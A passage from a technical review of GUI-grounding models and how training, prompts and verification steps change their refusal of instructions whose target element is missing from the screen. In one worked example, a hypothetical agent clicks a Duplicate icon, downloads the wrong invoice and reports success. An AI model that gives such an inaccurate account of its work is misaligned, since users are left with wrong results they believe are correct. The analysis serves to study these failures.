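Another possible safeguard is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. UI-Venus used one, but GTA1's published formula doesn't include one. The penalty can't explain the difference between the two sizes of UI-Venus, because both used the same penalty weight. It also measures drift only on the training instructions, all of which had a target, so a model could stay close to the original on those and still change a good deal on instructions for absent elements.

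Gu and colleagues could separate these explanations by testing copies of the 7B model saved after each training pass. If its refusal rate fell gradually over several passes, the length of training would be the likely cause. If the rate was already zero after the first pass, the smaller model's size or low starting rate would matter more.

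## Why did training on refusal examples change so little?

If models point at everything because their training data contains no refusals, adding refusals should help. Xie and colleagues built more than 2.6 million refusal examples and trained Jedi on some of them, yet they report that the model "rarely produces refusal responses". Its refusal rate on OSWorld-G was only 7.4%. The extra data may have had a small effect, since the Qwen2.5-VL models Jedi started from refused nothing on that benchmark. On VenusBench-GD, however, Jedi-7B refused less often than its starting model.

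### How many refusals did the models see?

Xie and colleagues made the refusal data by pairing existing instructions with unrelated screenshots. This produced 2,666,124 mismatched pairs from 165,235 screenshots, or about 16 instructions per screenshot. They inspected a sample by hand and judged that the vast majority of its pairs had no target.

Most of these pairs were not used in training. The paper's data statistics list a sampling rate of "Random:5%" for the refusal data and "All" for everything else. Five percent of 2,666,124 is about 133,306. The table below adds up the rest. A turn is one question with its answer, and a line is a conversation of one or more turns about one screenshot.

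| Part of the training data | Lines | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi's icon, component and layout data | 1,259,800 | 4,003,789 |
| Earlier public datasets, cleaned | 1,275,319 | 1,832,883 |
| In-house data | 1,392,016 | 1,486,289 |
| Refusals, after sampling | 133,306 | 133,306 |
| Total | 4,060,441 | 7,456,267 |
| Refusals as a share of the total | 3.3% | 1.8% |

Both shares are small, and which one matters more depends on whether the training software gives equal weight to each conversation or to each answer. The source lists 403,584 lines but only 251,837 turns for the icon descriptions, which is impossible if every line has at least one turn. If the turn count is raised to match the line count, the refusal share is still 1.8%.

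Xie and colleagues describe Jedi as a dataset of 4 million examples and mention 2.6 million refusals. The 4 million matches the first row of the table, which contains no refusals, so these figures don't show that most of the data teaches refusal.

If they had used every mismatched pair, refusals would have made up 27% of the turns and 40% of the lines. They give no reason for choosing 5%. They may have worried that so many refusals would make the model refuse valid instructions too.

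### Which explanations fit?

Several explanations fit this result, each inferred from how Xie and colleagues built the data and from later experiments. The share of refusals in the training data may have been too small, or the mismatched pairs too easy. The refusal examples may have used a different prompt or wording from the test. Supervised fine-tuning may also have been the wrong method.

The starting model may also have perceived screens poorly or had a strong tendency to give a location. Neither problem would explain why Jedi-7B refused fewer near-misses than the model it started from, though that test may have used different prompts for the two models.

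### One instruction on four screens

OSWorld-G includes an instruction to click the email address of Cindy Williams, who is not on the screen. The table shows four hypothetical screens where this instruction would have no target and, for each, the least a model would need to check to recognize that.

| Screen | What the model must check |
|---|---|
| A photo editor | Whether the program shows people or email addresses at all |
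| An address book with no similar name | Every visible name |
| An address book that lists Cindy Wilson | Every visible name, including the full surname |
| An address book that lists Cindy Williams with only a phone number | Her name, then the details next to it |

The photo editor screen is a mismatched pair, like those in Jedi's training data, so the model can tell that the element is absent just by recognizing the program. The other three screens show the right program, and the model has to search them for the element. The screen with Cindy Wilson is a near-miss, because changing the surname would make the instruction valid.

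Mismatched pairs do have advantages. They take very little work to make, since nobody has to write new instructions. Each instruction was also valid on some other screen, so its wording doesn't reveal that the model should refuse, and the model has to use the screenshot. Developers who write near-misses by altering instructions may introduce odd phrases that a model can learn to recognise without using the screenshot.

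A model can do very well on mismatched pairs just by learning to recognise the wrong program. Most of the refusal examples then have almost no loss left, so training on them teaches it little else.

### Why the useful share may be far below 2%

About 877,000 of Jedi's turns ask for a description of an element rather than its position. Excluding these, the models saw about 48 other turns for every refusal. Under the decision rule for supervised fine-tuning, a model trained on this mix should refuse only if its input is at least 48 times as likely when the target is absent as when it is present. A request for an email address paired with a screenshot of a photo editor easily meets this standard, because a valid request for an email address would almost never come with that screenshot. So the fact that refusals make up only 2% of these turns shouldn't by itself prevent a model from learning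 to refuse mismatched pairs.

The training data may include few examples of refusing when the screen shows the right program. The real figure is unknown, but suppose that 95% of the mismatched pairs show a program that plainly doesn't fit the instruction. The model would have to search for the target in only the other 5%, or about 6,700 examples, compared with about 6.4 million valid examples. When the program fits, pointing would therefore be correct nearly 1,000 times as often as refusing. Even if the model searched well, pointing would still be correct in most cases where it found no match.

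In this example, using all 2.6 million pairs instead of 5% of them would reduce the odds only to about 48 to 1. Replacing the 133,306 mismatched pairs with as many near-misses would have the same effect with a twentieth of the refusals.

Jedi-7B's accuracy suggests that these odds are hard to overcome. Its overall score on OSWorld-G implies that it clicked correctly on 301 of the 510 valid instructions, or 59%. Suppose it found no match in only a tenth of its 209 errors, or about 4% of valid screens. Even if it also found no match on every screen where the target was absent, that result would be only about 24 times more likely there than on a valid screen, which is below both thresholds. The model's evidence may have been stronger in training if those screens were easier than OSWorld-G's, but it would need to be about 40 times stronger to reach 1,000 to 1.

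Mistakes in the valid examples may have made matters worse. If 2% of them gave a position for an element that wasn't on the screen, that would be about 129,000 examples, nearly as many as there were refusals. These would mostly show the right program with the element missing, so they would train the model to point at a position on the screens where it most needs to refuse.

Xie and colleagues found noise in two of the public datasets they used. They filtered both with UI-TARS-72B, keeping only examples where its prediction matched the label. This should remove many misplaced boxes. But UI-TARS-72B almost never refuses, so if no element fit the instruction, it would probably pick the closest one. If that was also the labelled element, the filter would keep the example.

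The refusal data may contain the opposite mistake, with some examples labelled as refusals even though the element is present. An instruction such as "close the window" fits many screens, so it will sometimes match the random screenshot it is paired with. The manual inspection suggests that this was uncommon, but Xie and colleagues don't give an error rate.

### Did the refusals use a different prompt?

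A model can learn to refuse when given one prompt and still give coordinates when given another. Jedi's training data already ties the form of the answer to the prompt. Prompts that ask what an interface element looks like and does require prose. Most click instructions require a tool call with coordinates, and some of the layout data requires four bare numbers for a box. Jedi can therefore still write prose, but it has learned which prompts require it.

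One of the standard prompts for clicks would discourage refusal if the model took it literally. It describes a tool for controlling a computer and tells the model, "You must click on desktop icons to start applications." The model can't comply when the Firefox icon is absent. The prompt suggests waiting and taking another screenshot if a program doesn't open, but gives no advice for a missing icon.

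If the refusal examples had their own system prompt, or a sentence allowing the model to decline, then testing Jedi without that wording would understate what it had learned. The paper prints complete example conversations for the icon, component and layout data but none for the refusal data. The dataset card, Hugging Face's *JEDI*, lists refusal as one of four categories without giving the wording. Anyone who agrees to share their contact information can get the files, so the wording would be easy to check.

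Even a prompt that offers a refusal option can discourage its use. The *T2T Technical Report* includes a prompt that lets the model set a field called "present" to false, but also tells it to prefer "true" and give its best guess if a plausible match exists, even for "a partially described element". A model that followed this advice would point at Cindy Wilson. The advice suits the prompt's purpose, which is a first pass meant to miss as few real elements as possible, with stricter checks afterwards. But we could tell little from a low refusal rate under such a prompt about whether the model had noticed the wrong surname.

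A mismatch in wording can't easily explain all of Jedi's result. OSWorld-G only required the model to refrain from acting, so any clear refusal should have counted. Xie and colleagues also describe refusals as rare, not badly phrased. A mismatch in the prompt remains possible.

### Can weak perception explain it?

Weak perception should matter much more for near-misses than for mismatched pairs. Jedi-7B's starting model can detect some very obvious mismatches, as Hong and Quan found with unrelated photographs. Training such a model on mismatched screenshots might teach it how to word a refusal, but probably wouldn't improve its perception.

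Results for other models also suggest that the kind of absent target matters. InternVL3.5-8B and GPT-4o refused far more often for the missing icons in GUI-HalluBench than for the near-misses in VenusBench-GD, though differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of the gap.

Recognising that an element is missing also takes knowledge of the software. Xie and colleagues rewrote every OSWorld-G instruction so that it didn't require this knowledge. For example, they changed "Open the filter function for search settings" to a request to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Models generally did better with the rewritten instructions. A model that doesn't know that a funnel means "filter" can't tell whether the filter button is missing or just unfamiliar. If it refused in both cases, it would be wrong whenever the button was there. More refusal examples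 that pair spreadsheet instructions with music players wouldn't teach it what a funnel means.

But weak perception can't be the whole explanation for every model. In the yes-or-no test by Kwak and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized most of the cases in OSWorld-G where the target was missing. Nobody has reported the same test for Jedi. If Jedi answered correctly but still clicked when the target was missing, the problem would be its habit of pointing, or the prompt. If it answered "yes" to nearly everything, weak perception would be a better explanation, although its training could also have damaged its ability to answer such questions.

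### A model that learned from far fewer refusals

*LookAgain* is the most useful contrast with Jedi. It made refusal examples by overwriting the target in its own screenshot, so the rest of the screen still fitted the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning used about 600 of these among 70,000 examples, and reinforcement learning used about 300 among 20,000. Refusals therefore made up around 1% of the data, a smaller share than in Jedi, which had nearly 150 times as many.

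Yet the 8B version of LookAgain refused 31 of the 54 absent-target instructions in OSWorld-G (57.4%), and the 32B version refused 27. The 8B version also clicked correctly on 74.7% of the valid instructions, so it wrongly refused at most 25.3% of them. A model trained on few refusal examples can therefore still refuse often, and the small share of such examples can't be the only reason Jedi failed.

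Screenshots with the target erased may be better training data than mismatched pairs because they require the model to search a screen from the right program, as the tests do. However, overwriting part of a screenshot may leave a visible patch, and a model could learn to refuse when it sees one. The screenshots in OSWorld-G and VenusBench-GD have no such patches, so LookAgain must have learned something more general or inherited it from its starting model.

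Models may well inherit much of their tendency to refuse from the models they start from. LookAgain-8B started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which already refused 57.3% of the near-misses in VenusBench-GD when LookAgain's developers tested it. Their training raised this to 70.6%, and raised the rate for the 32B version from 55.1% to 69.6%. These are solid gains, but the starting models account for most of the final rates. Jedi-7B started from a model that refused 18.1%.

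LookAgain can also refuse explicitly through its "confirm" tool, and it can check a position before committing to it. After each proposal, it receives an enlarged crop with a red dot at the chosen point. For the Cindy Williams instruction, it might first pick Cindy Wilson, then read the surname in the crop and reject it. Jedi has to decide in one answer from the original screenshot.

The training methods also differed. Jedi used only supervised fine-tuning, while LookAgain added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reporting failure when the target was absent. Supervised fine-tuning raised LookAgain's score on UI-Vision, a test of locating elements in desktop software, from 23.3% to 37.5%, but its VenusBench-GD total fell from 61.5% to 60.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised the VenusBench-GD total to 69.8%. LookAgain's developers conclude that supervised fine-tuning alone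 was not enough for reliable decisions about refusal. This fits Jedi's result, though they don't give a refusal rate for the model after fine-tuning alone.

Another of the developers' experiments suggests that a few refusal examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. They trained a version that answers in one step, with and without refusal examples. It scored 47.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro with them and 55.7% without them. Every target in that test is present, and the developers attribute the lower score partly to false refusals. If this version used the same reinforcement-learning data as LookAgain, about 300 refusal examples were enough to make this difference.

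### What would each explanation predict?

A simple first test would be to run Jedi on mismatched pairs it hasn't seen. The 95% that Xie and colleagues left out come to about 2.5 million, and they have released the models and the data, so the test would need no new training. The table shows the expected result under each explanation, and the change that should increase refusals on OSWorld-G if that explanation is right.

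| Explanation | Refusal rate on unseen mismatched pairs | What should help on OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|
| Too few refusals | Low | More mismatched pairs |
| Mismatched pairs too easy | High | Near-misses, at the same share |
| Different prompt or wording | High with the training prompt, low with the test prompt | The training prompt |
| Habit of pointing in the starting model | Low | A starting model that refuses more |
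| Weak perception | Fairly high | Larger images or a better starting model |
| Supervised fine-tuning too weak | Low or moderate | Rewards for correct refusals |

A high rate would rule out the simplest version of the first explanation, because it would show that 133,306 examples were enough to teach Jedi their task. A low rate with the original training prompt would be more surprising, and would suggest that Jedi had barely learned from the refusal data. The researchers should also test Jedi on the original, valid pairs to check that it wasn't refusing indiscriminately.

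Separating the remaining explanations would take new training runs. Xie and colleagues came close when they trained the 3B model on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the icon, component and layout data for the same number of steps, but they didn't do the same with the refusal data. No published study appears to have varied the kind and share of refusals while holding everything else constant.

The basic experiment would need five versions of one model, all trained on the same valid examples. One would get no refusal examples. Two would get mismatched pairs, which would make up 2% of the data for one and 20% for the other, and two would get near-misses in the same proportions. Every prompt would give the model the same wording for a refusal, whether or not the target was present. According to Xie and colleagues, training the 3B model took about 20 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, or 1,280 processor-hours.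 Five runs of that length would need about 6,400 processor-hours, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

Jedi's method for making screenshots could supply the near-misses. Many of its screens come from code for web components, which a browser renders while software records the position of every element. Researchers could delete the target button from the code, render the page again and keep the instruction unchanged. The new screen would have no painted-over patch, and the same instruction would appear in both a valid example and a refusal. They would still need to check that no other element on the page did the same job. A deleted Save button, for example, might have a matching menu item.

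If training on 2% near-misses produced far more refusals than training on 2% mismatched pairs, the kind of example would be the main problem. If refusals increased only when either kind made up 20% of the training data, the share would matter more. The calculation above predicts that near-misses at 2% would work about as well as mismatched pairs at a much higher share, at least on screens from the right program. This prediction could easily be wrong, because it assumes that the model uses evidence correctly and that 95% of mismatched pairs are obvious.

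The 54 absent-target items in OSWorld-G are too few to compare these versions reliably, so the experiment should also use the 900 near-misses in VenusBench-GD and a new set of deleted targets. It should report false refusals on valid instructions. It should also include the separate yes-or-no question for each version, because a version that detects the missing button but still clicks would need a different remedy from one that can't detect it. Repeating the two 2% runs with Qwen3-VL as the starting model, then adding reinforcement learning to each, would show how much of LookAgain's advantage came from its refusal examples.

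## What raises the refusal rate, and what does it cost?

Jedi's mismatched pairs had little effect, but later projects have raised refusal rates by changing the training data, the prompt or the way the model gives its answer. The table compares several models before and after such a change. The first four rows use the English half of GUI-HalluBench, and the last two use VenusBench-GD.

| Change | Model | Refusal rate | Accuracy on real targets | Minimum gap (points) |
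|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-aware fine-tuning | Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% → 74.3% | 62.2% → 69.1% | 30.0 → 43.4 |
| Hallucination-aware fine-tuning | InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0% → 67.9% | 58.5% → 68.6% | 22.5 → 36.5 |
| Listing elements first | Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% → 68.5% | 62.2% → 65.3% | 30.0 → 33.8 |
| Listing elements first | Claude's computer-use system | 66.7% → 69.2% | 48.1% → 51.5% | 14.8 → 20.7 |
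| LookAgain | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.3% → 70.6% | 62.3% → 69.7% | 19.6 → 40.3 |
| LookAgain | Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.1% → 69.6% | 65.6% → 71.3% | 20.7 → 40.9 |

The minimum gap, calculated as the refusal rate plus accuracy minus 100%, is the least by which the refusal rate can exceed the false refusal rate. It is used here because neither set of results includes false refusal rates, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Accuracy on real targets rose in every row, so the models probably didn't just become more likely to refuse any instruction. However, a model can gain accuracy and still refuse more valid instructions if it used to get those instructions wrong.

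### Training on missing elements and lookalikes

Zhang and colleagues call their training method hallucination-aware fine-tuning. They collected 20,000 screenshots, half in English and half in Chinese, from sources not used for their benchmark, and listed the elements on each. They then used the same three models that had generated the benchmark's trick questions to generate new ones. One annotator removed the worst questions, which left 10,000 examples.

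These trick questions went into a mix with the 20,000 element lists and about 1.2 million public examples. About 970,000 of the public examples ask for the position of an element, and the rest are questions about screens and general conversation. The trick questions make up only 0.8% of the mix. If six in ten of them have no target, as in the benchmark, questions without a target make up about 0.5% of the mix.

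Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from 67.8% to 74.3% in English and from 69.6% to 76.9% in Chinese, which is roughly 40 more refusals in each language. InternVL3.5-8B's refusal rate rose 3.9 points in both languages. Accuracy on real targets also rose, by 5.8 to 10.1 points.

The experiment can't show which part of the mix raised refusal, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version without the trick questions or one without the element lists. The 970,000 ordinary examples are an unlikely cause, since training on valid instructions should make refusal rarer if it has any effect. Better parsing is a possible cause but has little support, because InternVL's parsing score rose slightly more than Qwen's (by 16.2 points against 14.2) while its refusal rate rose only about half as much. The trick questions are therefore the most plausible cause, though results from two models are weak evidence.

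The gains may also be partly specific to this test. The same three models proposed the missing elements for both the training data and the benchmark, so a fine-tuned model could learn what kinds of icons those models tend to propose. It could also learn that "No such icon" is an acceptable reply to a prompt that demands only coordinates. In that case, some of the new refusals would be for icons whose absence the original model could already detect. Testing the fine-tuned models on OSWorld-G or VenusBench-GD would help settle both questions.

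Refusal training can lower accuracy on valid instructions. Ant Group concedes that adding refusal to UI-Venus-1.5 may slightly lower scores on tests such as ScreenSpot-Pro, where every target is present. The one-step version of *LookAgain* lost far more, 8.1 of its 55.7 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, when its training included refusal examples. If false refusals caused the whole loss and were equally likely on easy and hard instructions, the model refused about 14.5% of valid instructions. The share would be higher if the refusals fell mainly on hard instructions, where a click would often have missed anyway.

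The refusal examples didn't even improve that version's total on VenusBench-GD, where refusing is sometimes correct. It scored 65.4% with them and 66.6% without.

### Changing only the prompt

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training. They prompted the model to list every icon and piece of text on the screen with its coordinates, and then use the list to find the element named in the instruction. In principle, the model should then detect that PowerPoint isn't on the list.

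Listing the elements raised the refusal rate by only 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points across four models and two languages, with an average of about 1.3. For Qwen3-VL-8B in English, the gain was 0.7 points, or about four items out of 600. Accuracy on targets that were present rose by about 2.5 points on average, so listing the elements seems to help more with choosing between lookalikes than with noticing that an element is absent.

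One reason may be that the prompt still ends with a request for coordinates only, so the model has better information but no option to refuse. The scoring is also puzzling. Under the benchmark's published rule, a reply counts as a refusal only if it contains no box coordinates, but a reply that follows this prompt contains a box for every element on the screen. Zhang and colleagues must have scored only the last part of each reply, or some models must have skipped the list.

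The main drawback of having the model list every element first is the extra time. One of the benchmark's example screens has 24 pieces of text and 19 icons, so the model would have to write out 43 descriptions and boxes before choosing where to click.

Simply telling the model how to refuse may raise the refusal rate more. The *T2T Technical Report* tested Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld-G with Alibaba's standard computer-use prompt, which includes an action for ending the task with the status "failure" but doesn't tell the model to use it when an element is missing. The model refused 3 of the 54 absent-target instructions (5.6%). LookAgain reports a refusal rate of 57.3% for the same model on VenusBench-GD, where the standard prompt explicitly offers [-1,-1] as a way to refuse.

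The two tests use different items, but the near-misses in VenusBench-GD should be harder to refuse, so the prompt's wording is a plausible explanation for most of the difference. A fair test would run both prompts on the same absent-target and valid instructions. None of these projects did that, so we don't know how many false refusals the extra sentence causes.

*Video2GUI* (2026), a system that turns videos into training data for agents, prompts the model to determine whether the target is "actually present and visible" and to record the verdict in a field called "feasible". The model gives a reason if the verdict is negative, and predicts a point and a box only if it is positive. Kwak and colleagues asked whether the target was present in a separate call. Asking for the verdict and the location in the same reply saves a call but leaves both judgements to one model in one pass.

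### Checking a click before committing to it

LookAgain lets the model review each box it proposes. The software returns the marked crop, which is 512 by 512 pixels, and the model can then propose another box or call "confirm". It uses "confirm" either to accept the last box or to reject the instruction with the status "failed" and a reason. The model has at most six rounds.

During reinforcement learning, the reward for each attempt was

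R = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × hit

On a valid instruction, the hit term is 1 if the model confirms a box whose centre is inside the target. On an absent-target instruction, it is 1 if the model ends with "failed". A needless refusal and a wrong click both receive a reward of 0.1 on a valid instruction, so training discourages them equally. Badly formed calls, excessive repetition of the same box and overlong replies receive no reward.

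On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 8B model's score rose from 47.1% to 60.2%, so this version seems to have avoided the drop that refusal examples caused in the one-step version. *LookAgain* attributes this to separating the check from the first guess.

That explanation is plausible, but the two versions also differ in how they were trained. LookAgain first learned from worked examples from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the one-step version apparently went straight to reinforcement learning. Some of the difference in results could come from those examples.

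The developers also tried the procedure on models without special training. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on a version of OSWorld-G with clearer instructions. Qwen3-VL-8B got worse because it abandoned correct clicks. In one published example, it also kept a wrong click, choosing the button next to the right one and confirming it without comment. A smaller model may therefore need training before a second look helps. Only total scores are available for these trials, so the effect on refusal alone could differ.

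Judging by its accuracy, the 8B model may have refused up to 30.3% of the valid instructions in VenusBench-GD. The developers could count these refusals directly from the "failed" calls. The procedure also takes longer because even a correct first guess needs a second call to confirm it, and small targets tend to take more rounds.

### A field for absence

T2T, the system described in the *T2T Technical Report*, needs refusals for a different reason. It works out from video tutorials where the person in the video clicked, and a guessed position for a menu that has already closed would become a wrong training example. It therefore requires a field called "present" with every position and checks doubtful cases in stages:

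1. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus receives the full screenshot and the prompt that favours presence. It returns the field, a point and its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. If it reports the element as present with a confidence below 0.6, a smaller model receives a crop around the point and answers yes or no to whether the element is there.
3. If either model reports the element as absent, Qwen3.7-Plus tries again, this time writing out its reasoning. The new prompt warns that menus may have closed, forbids guessing from where such elements usually are, and calls false "a normal, expected answer".

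If the last stage also finds nothing, T2T discards the click. This order doesn't catch confident mistakes. If the first stage picks the mail icon with a confidence of 0.9 when asked to find Firefox, neither of the later stages checks the choice. The report gives no refusal rate or false refusal rate for this procedure, so its effect is unknown.

The developers also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on some of the resulting data to produce T2T-8B, but left out the examples where the target was absent. Accuracy on the 510 valid instructions in OSWorld-G rose from 62.4% to 68.0%, while correct refusals fell from three to none.

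The report links T2T-8B's zero refusals to the lack of refusal examples in its training data, which fits the argument that training only on valid instructions makes refusal rarer. But the two models also had different prompts. T2T-8B's prompt required exactly one pointer action, while the original model could end the task instead. The difference of three refusals could also be chance, since two models equally likely to refuse would produce a three-to-none split about one time in four. Checking carefully for absent elements during data collection doesn't teach the trained model to refuse unless the refusals stay in the training data.

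### Does disagreement between repeated clicks reveal an absent target?

*SafeGround* leaves the grounding model as it is and tries to predict which clicks are wrong. It has the model answer each instruction ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It then divides the screen into small patches, groups neighbouring patches that received many clicks into regions, and gives each region a score S for how densely the clicks fall there. Three measures describe how much the answers disagree:

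ambiguity = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) ÷ S₁

dispersion = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ÷ ln M

lack of concentration = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

S₁ and S₂ are the two highest scores, M is the number of regions, and pᵢ is a region's share of the total score. The first measure is high when two regions are nearly tied, and the other two are high when the clicks spread over many regions. The final uncertainty score is a weighted sum of the three measures, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively.

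To choose a threshold, the developers run the model on instructions with known answers and, for each possible threshold, count the clicks it would accept and how many of those are wrong. From these counts they calculate an upper limit for the true share of wrong clicks, with 95% confidence. If a threshold accepts 200 clicks and 50 are wrong, the observed share is 25% and the upper limit is about 31%, so this threshold would satisfy a user who tolerates 34% but not one who tolerates 30%. SafeGround picks the highest threshold whose upper limit is within what the user tolerates. It accepts clicks at or below this threshold and passes the others to a stronger model, or stops.

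On ScreenSpot-Pro, a randomly chosen wrong click had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one between 63% and 82% of the time, depending on the model. With up to 34% of accepted clicks allowed to be wrong, Holo1.5-7B passed its uncertain clicks to Gemini 3 Pro, and the pair scored 58.7%, compared with 52.4% for Holo1.5 alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone. These error limits are loose, however, and GTA1-7B couldn't meet any of the tested limits below 46%.

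All these instructions have a target on screen, so the results don't show whether SafeGround catches absent targets. Its formula shows what it would need to catch them. The table gives the score for "open Firefox" on a screen without Firefox, assuming each group of clicks falls within one patch.

| Where the ten clicks land | Ambiguity | Dispersion | Lack of concentration | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
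| All on the mail icon | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Nine on the mail icon, one on a folder | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Five on the mail icon, five on a folder | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| In ten different places | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

(With a single region there is no runner-up, so SafeGround sets the ambiguity to at least 0.1. The dispersion formula has no value in that case, and the table counts it as zero.)

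SafeGround would catch the last two cases at most reasonable thresholds, but it would miss the first at any threshold that accepts any clicks. Agreement on a wrong element may well be common when the screen has one obvious lookalike. Near-misses are worse, since the original element usually matches everything in the instruction except one detail.

SafeGround's limit on wrong clicks doesn't cover absent targets. Suppose its threshold keeps wrong clicks to 34% of those it accepts when every instruction has a target. If a tenth of the instructions instead have no target, and SafeGround accepts clicks for these as often as for the others, the share of wrong clicks rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.34, or about 41%.

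Developers could include absent-target instructions when choosing the threshold and count every click on them as wrong. The limit would then hold again, as long as the mix of instructions stayed the same. But if the model is just as consistent when the target is missing, a lower threshold would mostly reject valid clicks, and strict limits might be impossible to meet. The 900 near-misses in VenusBench-GD would be enough to test this. Even if the method works, it needs ten answers for every click, and it detects only doubt about the position, so a planner using it wouldn't learn that Firefox is absent.

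### How many refusals would be correct?

The refusal rate is a percentage of absent-target instructions, while the false refusal rate is a percentage of valid ones. In ordinary use these groups may differ greatly in size, so most refusals can be mistakes even when the false refusal rate is low. For their final system, Kwak and colleagues chose a feasibility check that refused 68.5% of the absent-target instructions in OSWorld-G and 3.3% of the valid ones. If an agent issues 1,000 instructions and only 10 have no target, a check with those rates would refuse about 7 of the 10 and about 33 of the 990 valid ones, so about five out of six refusals would be mistakes.

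If 100 of the 1,000 instructions have no target, the same check makes about 69 correct refusals and 30 false ones, so about 70% of its refusals are correct. Correct and false refusals are equally common when 4.6% of the instructions have no target.

These counts are rough because the check made its 37 correct refusals on only 54 items. The true refusal rate could be from 55% to 79%, and the false refusal rate from about 2% to 5%. With 10 absent targets in 1,000, the check would still make at least 20 false refusals and no more than 8 correct ones.

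If LookAgain-8B's scores on VenusBench-GD carried over, it would also refuse about 7 of the 10 absent targets, but its number of false refusals is far less certain, anywhere from 0 to 300.

The share of absent targets in real use therefore matters as much as the model's two rates. The benchmarks don't show this share, because their designers chose how many absent targets to include. A developer would have to estimate it from a sample of the agent's own instructions.

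### When does a refusal option pay?

Let W be the cost of a wrong click on an absent target, and S the cost of stopping needlessly on a valid instruction. If π is the share of absent targets, R the refusal rate and F the false refusal rate, then refusing saves πRW per instruction and costs (1 − π)FS. It pays when

W/S > (1 − π)F ÷ (πR)

The table applies this to the check with R at 68.5% and F at 3.3%.

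| Absent targets | Correct refusals per 1,000 | False refusals per 1,000 | Refusing pays if a wrong click costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 33 | 48 needless stops |
| 1% | 7 | 33 | 4.8 needless stops |
| 5% | 34 | 31 | 0.9 needless stops |
| 10% | 69 | 30 | 0.4 needless stops |

Opening the mail program by mistake might do less harm than one needless stop, since the agent can close it and go on, while a stop may leave the task waiting for a person. If 1% of targets are absent, refusing wouldn't be worthwhile for such clicks. It clearly would be for a button that sends money or deletes a file, where one mistake could do as much harm as hundreds of needless stops. A developer could run the check only before clicks that are hard to undo.

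The formula somewhat understates the value of refusal, because it assumes that the model would have clicked correctly on every valid instruction it refused. Some of those refusals would have prevented misses. If half of them did, and a miss also has a penalty of W, the threshold at 1% absent targets falls from 4.8 needless stops to 1.4. Researchers could measure the actual share by making the model click for each valid instruction it refused and counting the misses.

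A more sensitive check should be judged only on the refusals it adds. Another of Kwak and colleagues' prompts produced refusals for 72.2% of absent targets and 9.9% of valid instructions. If 1% of targets were absent, it would add about 0.4 correct refusals and 65 false ones per 1,000 instructions, compared with the first check. By the simple formula, the switch would be worthwhile only if a wrong click were worse than about 180 needless stops. The higher refusal rate comes from only two more items out of 54, so even this estimate may be too favourable to the switch.

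Making false refusals less disruptive can help as much as improving the model. If a refusal triggers a second check by a stronger model, as in T2T and in SafeGround's arrangement with Gemini, a false refusal may delay the task by only a few seconds. Suppose the target is absent in 1% of instructions, and the second check overturns four in five false refusals and one in ten correct ones. False refusals would fall from 33 to about 7 per 1,000 instructions, and correct ones from 7 to about 6. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If both misread the same small icon, the second check adds a delay without correcting the error.

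## What happens when the locating model is part of an agent?

The harm from a wrong click depends on what the agent does next. In an agent with a planner and a separate grounding model, the planner gets a new screenshot after every click and must judge from it whether the click had the intended effect.

### One missing button, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to download invoice 1043 as a PDF. The accounting website lists invoices in a table, and each row has a Duplicate icon and a small menu. The Download option is inside the menu.

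1. The planner assumes that each row has a Download button, as on many similar sites, and passes on the instruction "click the Download button for invoice 1043".
2. The grounding model finds the right row and returns the position of the Duplicate icon, the nearest match.
3. The click creates a copy, numbered 1044, and opens it.
4. The planner sees an open invoice with the right customer, the right amount and a Download button. This looks like progress, so it requests a click on that button.
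5. The grounding model locates the button correctly. The agent downloads invoice 1044 and reports success.

The user now has the wrong document and an extra invoice in the accounts. The planner could have caught the error at step 4 by reading the invoice number, but the coordinates from step 2 looked no different from those of a correct click. Even a planner that noticed something odd would have to work out whether the button didn't exist, the grounding model had missed it, or the page was still loading.

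If the grounding model had refused, the page would be unchanged and the planner would have evidence that its assumption was wrong. It could then open the menu, scroll, describe the button differently or ask the user. Returning a reason with the refusal would help more than returning [-1,-1] alone, since "this row has only a Duplicate icon and a menu" suggests where to look next.

Such errors can matter even if they are rare. If a planner names a missing element in 1% of its steps, a 30-step task has a 26% chance of including at least one such step.

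Some agents already check for clicks that went wrong. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a separate grounding model. After each action, the agent's planner looks for the expected visual result. If the same action twice fails to change the screen, the planner must switch to another method, such as a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times, it must change its strategy. The check for the expected result might catch the invoice error, but neither repetition rule would, because each click opened or did something new.

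With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, removing the completion checks lowered the agent's OSWorld score from 71.7% to 68.8%, while removing the rules against loops lowered it by only 0.04 points. These figures cover every kind of mistake, so they are weak evidence about absent targets.

### When one model plans and clicks

An agent that uses one model for everything has no separate grounding step, but the model still has to choose between clicking, exploring and stopping. Unlike a separate grounding model, it also has the user's goal and the history of the task, so it can detect conflicts that a grounding model would miss.

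Huang and colleagues tested this choice. They define an instruction as feasible if it meets two conditions:

V(q, g) = L(q) ∧ C(q, g)

Here q is the instruction and g is the current screenshot plus the history. L is true if the instruction makes sense in itself, and C is true if the screen supports it. L is false for "Click the Outlook icon, but do not touch the screen." C is false for a request for an item under $500 when the only item shown costs $842.03. Most instructions whose target is absent are like the second example.

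For the test, two AI models rewrote instructions from three collections of phone tasks so that each contained one conflict, and two annotators checked every rewrite. The test set has 1,800 ordinary instructions, 822 that contradict themselves and 874 that conflict with the screen. On a conflicting instruction, the model succeeds only if it ends the task and reports failure.

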